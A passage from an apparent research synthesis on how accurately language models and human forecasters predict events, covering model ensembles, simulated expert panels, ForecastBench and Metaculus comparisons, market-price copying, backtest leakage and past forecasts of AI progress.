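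The best team had two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. Teams were scored on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out Grok lowered the score by about 1.7 points, even though it was only the third most accurate model on its own. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1, because their forecasts were so similar that other models could easily replace them.

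These differences are small, and Aitchison and colleagues chose the best team using the same questions they scored it on. They give no confidence intervals and regard the ranking as more reliable than the exact figures. Still, Douven's results suggest the same conclusion. The method that learned weights from past questions gave more weight to models whose errors differed from the others' (a correlation of 0.48) and hardly any more to the more accurate ones. With only 15 models, this correlation falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

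### Letting models discuss their forecasts

Human forecasters often improve when they compare their reasons. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) tested whether language models do too, using 202 questions from a Metaculus tournament. Three models forecast each question separately, read one another's forecasts and reasons, and then forecast again. The researchers took the median of the three forecasts before and after this exchange.

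Some groups contained GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others contained three copies of one of these models. The models in a group either all received the same background information or each received a different part of it. Schneider and Schramm measured accuracy by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.693.

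| Group | Background information | Before discussion | After discussion | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Three different models | Divided among them | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Three copies of one model | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Three copies of one model | Divided among them | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a change at least this large if discussion made no difference. Only the first row's p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05, and it would be slightly above it after the standard adjustment for running four tests. The gain is also small, comparable to raising the typical probability given to the actual outcome from 60.6% to 61.8%.

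Discussion might help by letting models pool information, but the experiment couldn't test this properly. The background information came from Metaculus comments that a model had shortened. It didn't significantly improve the first forecasts, so sharing it could add little.

### Changing the instructions

Rewording the instructions is a much easier way to try to improve a forecast. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 prompts with a plain request for a probability, using four models from 2024 and 100 ForecastBench questions.

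In the main analysis, none of the 37 prompts was significantly better than the plain request, and two were significantly worse. Asking for Bayesian reasoning raised the Brier score by 0.030, and asking the model to propose several answers and choose among them raised it by 0.033. A simpler analysis did find small gains from three prompts, two of which asked how often similar events happen.

The team then tested 18 longer prompts, including combinations of the more promising ones, and added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. Again, no prompt reliably improved the forecasts. A prompt that superforecasters had written for an earlier study made them worse.

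Telling a model that it was a superforecaster improved its score by only 0.001, which suggests that giving one model five job descriptions is unlikely to produce five different experts. The models in the study are now old and had to answer without searching, so the study couldn't test instructions on how to search, which may matter a great deal.

### Simulated experts in AI risk

Researchers have nevertheless tried this for AI risk, where suitable experts are scarce. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop that discussed whether simulated experts could replace or supplement human ones. The paper recommends using simulated experts in a structured procedure such as the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s. In a Delphi study, experts answer separately, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again.

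*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) shows why it is tempting to replace human experts with language models. The project, led by the non-profit SaferAI, estimates how much AI would increase the damage from nine kinds of cyberattack. One scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller companies, required 50 estimates from each expert, and all nine scenarios required thousands. The team asked 43 experts to take part, and nine agreed.

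Those nine gave their estimates for the ransomware scenario in two rounds, with a workshop in between. The team also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented experts, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. The simulated experts' estimates of each attack step's chance of success were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away.

The simulated experts agreed much less with the human experts on quantities without an upper limit, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, where their estimates were up to 70% lower. The model multiplies these quantities, so the differences grow. If three of them are each half as large, the result is one eighth as large. In some cases, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

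The simulated experts were also less consistent. They sometimes predicted less damage from a more capable AI, although they were told it could do everything the weaker one could. For the other eight scenarios, the team had only simulated estimates, which one human expert checked for implausible values. The team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions.

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, repeated the ransomware study with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. (Fritz also worked on the original.) They found the same pattern: close agreement on probabilities and much less on the number of attackers and attacks. They also repeated an earlier study in which two human panels estimated how likely attackers would be to develop working malware with the help of AI systems of different abilities:

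| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| First and second human panels | 16.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and the first human panel | 12.8 points |
| GPT-5.1 and the first human panel | 5.0 points |
| GPT-5.1 as five security experts and as five superforecasters | 3.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 as five security experts and as five superforecasters | 1.9 points |

GPT-5.1 was closer to the first human panel than the second human panel was. This is encouraging, but it reflects the low agreement among the humans as much as the model's performance. It also isn't evidence of accuracy, because nobody knows the true probabilities and both groups could be wrong.

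Lorenz and Fritz checked simulated panels against known answers by asking them to estimate AI systems' scores on cybersecurity benchmarks. The estimates were good, but the panelists' ranges were too narrow, containing the true score in 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. The panels also differed from human experts on questions about the more distant future. In a repeat of a 2019 study on melting ice sheets, both models' estimates of sea-level rise by 2050 under strong warming were about half the human experts'.

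### Why model panels err together

The ransomware study contains a clear example of a shared mistake. One question asked how much money attackers receive when a victim pays. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that those who pay give an average of $550,000. Four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from the product of these figures, $165,000, which is the average over all victims, when they should have started from $550,000.

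The mistake appeared in panels from two companies' models, so changing the model wouldn't have fixed it. Lorenz and Fritz found the cause by reading the simulated experts' reasoning, and fixed the mistake by stating the question more clearly. When they ran it again, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median at every level of AI ability.

Members of a simulated panel usually share a base model, and assigning them different jobs does little to vary their forecasts. In the ransomware study, first-round forecasts differed by 2.4 percentage points between personas on the same model and by 4.8 points between models given the same persona. After the panelists had read a summary of one another's answers, the difference between personas fell to 0.5 points, while the difference between models was still 4.4. Personas on the same model then looked almost unanimous, although they had received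 no new evidence about attacks.

The similarity of the forecasts also limits what averaging can achieve. The gain in Brier score from taking the mean equals the variance of the forecasts, so it is less than 0.001 when probabilities differ by about 2.4 percentage points. Bridgewater's ten runs gained 0.004 from averaging, which implies a typical spread of about six percentage points. Those runs also shared a base model, but each did its own search. Having each run do its own research may therefore produce more useful variety than giving each a different job description, though the two studies used different models and questions.

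Separate searches can return the same pages. If ten runs all find a news article that calls the 2023 researcher survey new, they may all give too much weight to old opinions. Aitchison and colleagues collected the research for each question before the models made their forecasts, so some of the similarity they found may come from shared sources rather than the models.

Different companies also train their models on much of the same text. The best available measure of how similar this makes the models' errors is still the correlation of 0.59 that Fortuna and Bertalanič found, but they tested small models estimating quantities, not leading models forecasting events. Aitchison and colleagues measured how similar the models' probabilities were, which doesn't show how similar their errors were, because good forecasters should often agree.

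Shared training data are a particular problem for forecasts of AI progress. If ten simulated experts all forecast AGI in the 2030s, they may just be repeating the researcher survey, LEAP's reports and years of online argument about timelines.

Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the spread of first-round answers and by disagreement between base models, not by how closely the panel agrees at the end. Even these measures can understate uncertainty, because they don't detect mistakes that all the models share.

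## Accuracy of language models and human forecasters on general questions

The case for including a model's own forecast alongside the experts' depends on how accurate such forecasts have been. The best evidence comes from ForecastBench and a series of Metaculus tournaments, two ongoing contests between forecasting systems and skilled human forecasters. Entrants forecast elections, wars, prices, sport and many other subjects before the outcomes are known. In 2026, the best systems became roughly as accurate as the human forecasters in both contests.

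### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, whose original design Karger, Chen and colleagues describe in *ForecastBench* (2024). Every two weeks a program draws a new set of questions from a large bank. Half of the current set are "dataset questions", which the program writes by filling in templates with public statistics. One from September 2025 asked whether the Philippines would have more riots in a 30-day period than its recent average. The other half are "market questions", such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, taken from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and a RAND forecasting site. A system's overall score is the average of its scores on the two halves.

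The human standard dates from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered 200 questions over nine days. Each began with 20 random questions and worked alone until about halfway through, when they could see and discuss one another's forecasts. Each question received eight forecasts on average, and the benchmark uses their median. The superforecasters have not answered any questions for the benchmark since.

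Newer models therefore face different questions from the ones the superforecasters answered, so their raw Brier scores aren't comparable. In an October 2025 update, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, introduced a difficulty-adjusted score. For market questions, it compares a forecaster's error with the market's own error. Here are two invented forecasters who answered different questions:

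| | Brier score | Market's Brier score on the same questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla, hard questions | 0.18 | 0.20 | −0.02 |
| Dev, easy questions | 0.08 | 0.05 | +0.03 |

Carla has the worse raw score but ranks higher, because she did better than the market and Dev did worse. Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from how well all the forecasters did on them. For both kinds of question, it then converts the result back to the ordinary Brier scale.

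### From a clear gap to a statistical tie

| Date | Best system | Its gap to the superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 launch | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.026 |
| October 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 0.020 |
| January 2026 | Grok 4.20 (preview) and a system from the company Cassi AI | 0.017 |
| July 2026 | A newer system from Cassi AI | Too small to tell from zero |

At the launch of ForecastBench, Karger and colleagues reported a Brier score of 0.096 for the superforecasters, 0.121 for the median member of the public and 0.122 for the best model. That model had access to the market price on market questions, and the best model without prices scored 0.136.

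By October 2025 the public's median had dropped from second place to 22nd. GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081. The superforecasters' forecasts were the same as before, but the scoring method had changed. Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models were improving by about 0.016 a year and would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

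The tie came a little sooner. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system had a p-value of 0.41, so luck could easily explain the gap. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. A high p-value doesn't prove that two forecasters are equally good, since a small sample can hide a real difference. The institute called the results more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

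Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no named system had done before. On dataset questions alone, 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters in the preliminary rankings.

The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. No results seem to have appeared by early December, so the comparison still uses the 2024 forecasts.

### Bots against professionals on Metaculus

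Metaculus collects new human forecasts for each of its contests between bots and professionals. In its spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots (automated forecasting systems) answered 297 scored questions, and ten Pro Forecasters, people with excellent records on the site, answered 99 of them. Metaculus then compared the professionals as a team with a team of the ten bots that had done best on the other 198 questions, so that luck on the shared questions couldn't affect which bots it chose.

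The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it. The bots answered in the last hour and a half of that period and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. For a question that resolves "yes", the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / professionals' probability)

If the bots said 60% and the professionals 70%, the bots score about −15. Zero means that the teams did equally well.

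| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

A score of −20 is roughly what the bots would get by giving 41% to outcomes that the professionals gave 50%. At −0.26, they would be giving those outcomes 49.9%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the summer result, with a p-value of 0.935. The interval in the last row is calculated from that p-value and is consistent with a modest lead for either the bots or the professionals.

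The bots did not improve steadily before 2026. Their scores were lower in the first half of 2025 than in 2024, though the intervals are wide enough that nothing may have changed. Most of the gap then disappeared between two contests. The spring interval is also less than half as wide as the one before it, although the number of questions was nearly the same (99 and 93). The size of the gap therefore varied much less from question to question, probably because the two teams' forecasts had become more alike.

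In spring the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins. The bots were ahead on numerical questions (3.47) and behind on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and multiple choice (−5.02), though these samples are small. Individually, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer.

Adding bots to the team helped only while the team was small. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did progressively worse until the decline levelled off at about 50 bots. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, about the same as the ten best bots of 2024. Averaging every available forecasting system could therefore lose most of two years' progress.

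The successful bots also combine a language model with search tools and code. Metaculus enters its own simple bots, which search the news and answer one standard prompt five times. The best of these ranked second out of 96 bots in the second quarter of 2025, 14th out of 134 that autumn and 18th out of 173 in spring 2026, as other developers made better use of their search tools and code. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems.

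Bots and people compete on the same leaderboard in the Metaculus Cup. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a bot from Preseen, a company he works with, came third in the spring 2026 Cup. On 20 August, with the summer Cup still running, bots held five of the top ten places, including first.

He compares these to exhibition results. One reason for caution is that a bot can answer every question, while most people answer only some. One of Metaculus's own bots placed 33rd among 1,130 people in the spring Cup, but it also placed 33rd among the 54 who forecast on more than three quarters of the questions, which put it in the bottom half of that group.

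### An old baseline and easy questions

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, disputes the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast*, published about a week after the July announcement, objects that AI systems keep improving while the human score comes from one exercise in 2024, in which people worked "largely alone, with minimal updating". The point about comparing improving systems with an old human score is correct, and the Forecasting Research Institute makes it in its own caveats. The description of how people worked is only half right. The superforecasters could discuss their forecasts for about half of the exercise, but they did forecast once and stop, whereas superforecasters normally revise their forecasts as news comes in.

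The difficulty adjustment is meant to make scores from the two periods comparable, but it assumes that prediction markets were equally accurate in both. If markets have become more accurate since 2024, recent systems face a harder comparison than the superforecasters did, and their scores understate their forecasting ability. If markets have become less accurate, the scores overstate it.

In the Metaculus contests, professionals and bots answer the same questions in the same week, so the human baseline is not outdated. Good Judgment cited these contests in July as evidence that people were still ahead "by a large margin", which was true of the results then available. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported the spring result in September, and the summer result has pointed the same way. An outdated human baseline therefore can't fully explain the tie.

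Another objection is that dataset questions give an obvious advantage to a system that can quickly look up a data series and work out how often it rises. The Forecasting Research Institute accepts this and regards market questions as the better test of judgement. Good Judgment replies that many market questions can also be answered by looking up data, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. According to *The Copier Line*, an analysis by the pseudonymous writer Dominus (2026), about half of ForecastBench's market questions are also nearly settled, with prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%.

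These objections limit what parity means but don't refute it. A system that forecasts inflation or temperature as well as a superforecaster is useful. The results are weaker evidence about questions with little data, where nobody can look up how often something similar has happened.

According to Good Judgment, some superforecasters also pointed out that AI developers get many attempts. With hundreds of entries, the top one was probably lucky as well as good. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could exploit this. Suppose that a benchmark has many questions about US politics and that each candidate has an even chance of winning the next presidential election. A system that picks a winner and answers every question accordingly will score very well half the time and very badly otherwise. This gives it a better chance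 of coming first than a system that forecasts 50%. The Metaculus team comparison is less vulnerable to this strategy because a bot has to do well on one set of questions before its forecasts count on another.

### Copying the market price

ForecastBench shows entrants in its main ranking a recent price for each market question. Bastani and colleagues looked into why GPT-4.5 did so well on these questions in 2025 and found that it was mostly repeating the price. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices, and half were within 0.5 percentage points of the price. On 26 of 122 questions, it gave the exact price.

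Copying the market price is a sensible way to get a good score, since market prices are usually accurate. But it reveals little about the model's own ability, and it loses some accuracy because the price is normally ten days old when forecasts are due.

Good Judgment complained that the July 2026 announcement didn't mention copying, and that nobody had examined whether the new leaders do it. Dominus examined this in August, using 423,396 forecasts from ForecastBench. Of 527 entries with enough resolved market questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market price. None did significantly better after correction for the number of tests.

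Dominus sums this up by saying that no entry demonstrably beat the price it was shown, but the test was somewhat harsher than that. It compared entries with the price on the day the forecasts were due, whereas entrants saw the price from ten days earlier. The newer price has a Brier score of 0.077 and the older one 0.084, so a system could improve on the price it was given and still score worse than the newer one. On the leaderboard, 69 of the 273 entries beat an estimate of what copying the older price would score. Dominus doesn't report how many of those 69 could be explained by luck.

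Without the correction, only Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) stand out. Dominus argues that these two don't need the correction because other people had singled them out beforehand. That is fair for the superforecasters, who have been the human standard since the start. It is less convincing for Cassi, which the Forecasting Research Institute had singled out because it came top on largely the same questions. Cassi's lead over the superforecasters is also much smaller than its uncertainty, since only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions have resolved.

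The superforecasters also saw market prices, and some used them. One wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right". The comparison with the AI systems is therefore fairer than it would seem from the complaint that they copy market prices, but neither score measures how well anyone forecasts without a market price.

In its own test runs, the institute asked basic models the same market questions with and without the market price. Dominus calculates that, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100, these models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price unchanged would have scored about 71. So the models were barely better than always answering 50% when they didn't have the price, and less accurate than the price when they did. They had no search tools. The leading systems are much better, but their developers haven't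 published a comparison of this kind.

Cassi openly uses market prices. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, describes the version that ranked joint second in January 2026. After making its forecast, the system compares it with the market price, and if the two are far apart, a model can revise the forecast. This improved the system's overall Brier score by nearly 0.01, more than half of the remaining gap to the superforecasters.

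An AI system can also pick up market prices through search, even if nobody supplies them. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test on the US central bank's interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did as well as the market but no better. According to its explanations, the system relied heavily on trackers of market prices. Before the cut in September 2025, superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI had at one point dropped below 90%. These figures cover only one decision, so they prove little.

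### Why a copied price is not a second opinion

Where a system got its forecast matters a great deal when the forecast goes into a table with others, though it matters little to someone who only wants an accurate number. If the system repeats the market price, it is repeating a summary of the traders' views, so listing both counts the same traders twice.

If three forecasting systems copy a market price of 30%, their agreement with the market provides no new evidence about the event, even though it looks like strong confirmation.

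Most systems probably do something in between, which makes the problem harder to spot. If a system's answer is 80% market price and 20% its own judgement, and it says 34% when the market says 30%, its own judgement is 50%:

0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 50% = 34%

A reader would see two forecasts that nearly agree, even though the system's own forecast is far from the market's. In practice nobody knows the weights, so outsiders can't do this calculation.

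A system whose forecasts closely match market prices hasn't necessarily copied them, since good forecasters often agree. The cleanest check is to run the system again with market prices blocked, but it is difficult to block them completely. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a Manifold question on whether AI would get at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and explaining their reasoning since May 2023, so models may have been trained on the traders' forecasts and reasons.

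If a collector can't establish that a system made its forecast without using the market price, it is safer to enter either the forecast or the price, but not both. Cassi's record on ForecastBench would be a reason to prefer the system's forecast if its advantage persists. A system that has seen the price and has no such record adds no information beyond the price.

### Leakage in tests on past questions

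ForecastBench and Metaculus can't score forecasts until the questions resolve, which takes weeks or months. To get faster results, developers often test a system on questions that have already resolved and try to restrict it to information from before the outcome was known. Paleka and colleagues explain several ways information about the outcome can still reach the system.

The way test questions are chosen can reveal their answers. For example, someone in 2021 might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If a developer in 2025 uses only questions that have resolved, the answer to this one must be "no", because "yes" couldn't be confirmed until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset had resolved early in this way, and that at least 10% in another were trivial for a similar reason. A developer can avoid this by keeping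 only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

Writing questions from news reports after the events causes a different problem, because news mostly covers things that happened. One dataset included a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask in advance.

Search engines' date limits are also unreliable. Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese organisation Nihon Hidankyo with results limited to January–September 2024. One result, supposedly from January, mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize that the organisation won that October. Even correctly dated results can reveal hints of later events. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute, because the search engine's present-day ranking reflects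 what became important later.

A model may know about events after its official knowledge cutoff. GPT-4o's was October 2023, and it denied knowing of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. It may have guessed, since newspapers were already discussing a visit in October. Testing a model only on events after its release is safer, but it removes most of the speed advantage of testing on past events.

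Many developers look for leakage by comparing a model's scores before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check doesn't work. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved after their cutoffs, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions, a difference that developers using the usual check would have mistaken for leakage. The explanation that doesn't involve leakage is that a model knows more about the world close to its cutoff, and this knowledge becomes outdated.

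They also show why a little leakage does a lot of damage. Suppose a model would honestly have said 40% and the event happened, for a squared error of 0.36. If a faint memory of the outcome moves it halfway towards 100%, it says 70% and its error is 0.09. Half of the leaked information has removed three quarters of the error. In general, if leakage moves a forecast by a fraction *w* of the distance to the truth, the error falls by

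w × (2 − w)

Leakage inflates scores most on questions with surprising outcomes, where a good forecaster without the leaked information would have been furthest off.

Zhang and Stadie propose two better checks. One looks for a sudden jump in errors right at the cutoff, because errors from outdated knowledge should increase gradually. The other compares the model with a second one whose training data end before any of the test events. They found one clear sign of leakage at a cutoff among the leading models they examined. Five other models that had looked suspicious under the usual check showed no significant jump. Tests on past questions can therefore be useful, but a score means little unless the developer has run a check like these.

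### Conditional forecasts

Models also match human forecasters only on plain questions about whether something will happen. Many forecasts about AI are conditional, such as "if progress is rapid, what happens to jobs?", and models have done worse when they have to relate two events.

The original ForecastBench included pairs of questions, for which models had to estimate the chance of each combination of outcomes, such as both events happening or neither. This requires some idea of how the events are connected. If a recession has a 20% chance and a record high in the stock market has a 50% chance, multiplying them gives a 10% chance of both, but the real chance should be much lower because recessions tend to bring share prices down.

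On these pairs, the best model, GPT-4o, had a Brier score of 0.130. Karger and colleagues had not asked the superforecasters about the pairs, so they multiplied the superforecasters' separate probabilities as if the events were unrelated. Even with this crude method, the superforecasters scored 0.076. Their lead over the best model was 0.054, compared with 0.026 on single questions. The models tested are now more than two years old.

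The newer evidence is second-hand. Alexander spoke to people at the Forecasting Research Institute, who had tested models about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. They expect gradual improvement and think the best systems are still behind superforecasters on conditional questions, but wouldn't guess whether the systems are better or worse than an average smart person. A new benchmark should give a better measure within months.

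Even a good conditional forecast may not show a policymaker what effect a choice would have. Alexander gives the example of forecasting whether the economy will be bad if the Democrats win an election. It might be bad because a bad economy helped them win, so the forecast wouldn't show voters how the Democrats would affect the economy. Similarly, a forecast might predict more AI accidents if governments regulate heavily, because accidents may cause the regulation.

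Nobody can rerun history to find out which forecasts of cause and effect were right. The institute's researchers are therefore using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which they can load a saved game, change one thing and replay it many times. This may show whether models can tell a cause from a coincidence, but not how well they would do so with a real economy.

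## The record of humans and models in forecasting AI progress

Forecasting systems have caught up with skilled people on questions about elections, wars, prices and sport. Far fewer questions about AI have resolved. On most of those that have, people underestimated how fast AI systems would improve, and the little evidence about models suggests that they do too.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of its 172 questions that had resolved by 2025. On four AI benchmarks, both groups had given low probabilities to what happened:

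| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better here, but this may be due more to optimism about their own field than to insight. Climate experts were also more optimistic than superforecasters, and their optimism about climate technology proved wrong. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate.

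Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

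AI experts and superforecasters also underestimated AI progress in an earlier contest, according to Sarma and colleagues. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked the contest's forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters on the platform Hypermind were furthest off, while the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt were the best calibrated.

### LEAP's forecasts so far

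LEAP's panelists began forecasting in mid-2025, when many of these surprises were already known. They were still too low on most of the measures that Todd, who joined the panel that August, compares with outcomes:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 23% of experts expected at least 90% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard section | Median expert: 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
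| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Medians of 3 to 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work hours that generative AI assists, end of 2025 | About 4% | 5.7% |

The programming result calls for some caution because, as a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post pointed out, the set had only 15 problems. When LEAP asked the question, the best four models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2's 33% was five problems, two more than those four models had solved together. An AI with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more of 15 about one time in 20, and the chance that at least one model would do so by luck rises with the number of models tried. Luck is a very unlikely explanation for 53%, or eight problems,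 which the same AI would reach less than once in 2,000 attempts.

The time-horizon forecasts had hardly any time to go wrong, because METR published the 3.1-hour result three days before the survey closed. Forecasting Research Institute staff noted that the result was already within the range of the median forecasts, with more than seven months of the year left. In October, Todd thought his forecast of six hours was on track.

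The LEAP panelists' forecast for work hours was too low, but they had expected faster growth than occurred. LEAP's question gave an outdated baseline of 2%, so their forecast of 4% implied a doubling. The corrected baseline was 4.1%, and the actual figure of 5.7% was only about 40% higher. Listing this in a synthesis as another example of experts underestimating AI would blame them for an error in the question.

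### A famous mathematics problem

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. The median estimate in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. AI solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, and *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) lists another, the Riemann hypothesis, as the latest long-standing problem to be solved.

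A median of 2054 doesn't rule out 2026, since a researcher could give an even chance by 2054 and still allow a few per cent for the first two years. LEAP's forecasts are easier to score because they are probabilities. The median expert gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, and the 2026 proofs make the answer "yes" to all three. The squared errors are 0.81, 0.64 and 0.16. Their average is 0.54, more than twice the 0.25 for always answering 50%. But the three errors reflect a single surprise, because the same proof settled all three questions.

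People who followed AI closely and made forecasts much nearer to the date did no better. Todd had put the chance at 7% by December 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new ideas. Mathematicians were surprised too. OpenAI released solutions to over a hundred further problems on 6 October, and Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected responses over the next few days. Tim Santens wrote that he had thought one of the results was "complete science fiction".

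### Forecasts that were about right or too fast

The best counter-evidence is AI Digest's survey about 2025. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) gives the dates: 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the outcomes at the end of the year:

| Measure | Level when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
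| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

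The benchmark forecasts were good. Across the five benchmarks, the expected gain averaged about 90% of the actual gain. Revenue was almost twice the forecast, and public concern was less than a third of the level forecast.

Timing helped the survey's accuracy on the benchmarks, because OpenAI announced o3, a much stronger model, while the survey was open. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, o3's 24% on FrontierMath already beat the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered in the weeks before the announcement. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* ranks 413 of the forecasters, 275 of whom answered after the announcement. So the accurate figure of 40% for FrontierMath owes a lot to people who had just seen o3's surprising result.

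Part of the revenue error came from old data. The survey gave a starting level of $4.7 billion, which used an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, but Epoch AI estimates that the level was about $6.4 billion at the end of that year. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times. Applying that growth to Epoch AI's estimate gives about $22 billion, which closes 40% of the gap between the forecast and actual revenue. The rest of the gap remains because forecasters underestimated growth, which was about 4.8 times.

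The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose, which gives a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. (OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion.)

Accuracy on benchmark forecasts didn't show who was right about the longer term, because respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence later predicted the benchmarks about as well as those who expected it sooner. Half of the respondents expected it by 2030, and the AI Futures Project remarks that their record would "naively" suggest the world is on track for that. Those who expected it later may think that benchmark scores are weaker evidence of how close such machines are.

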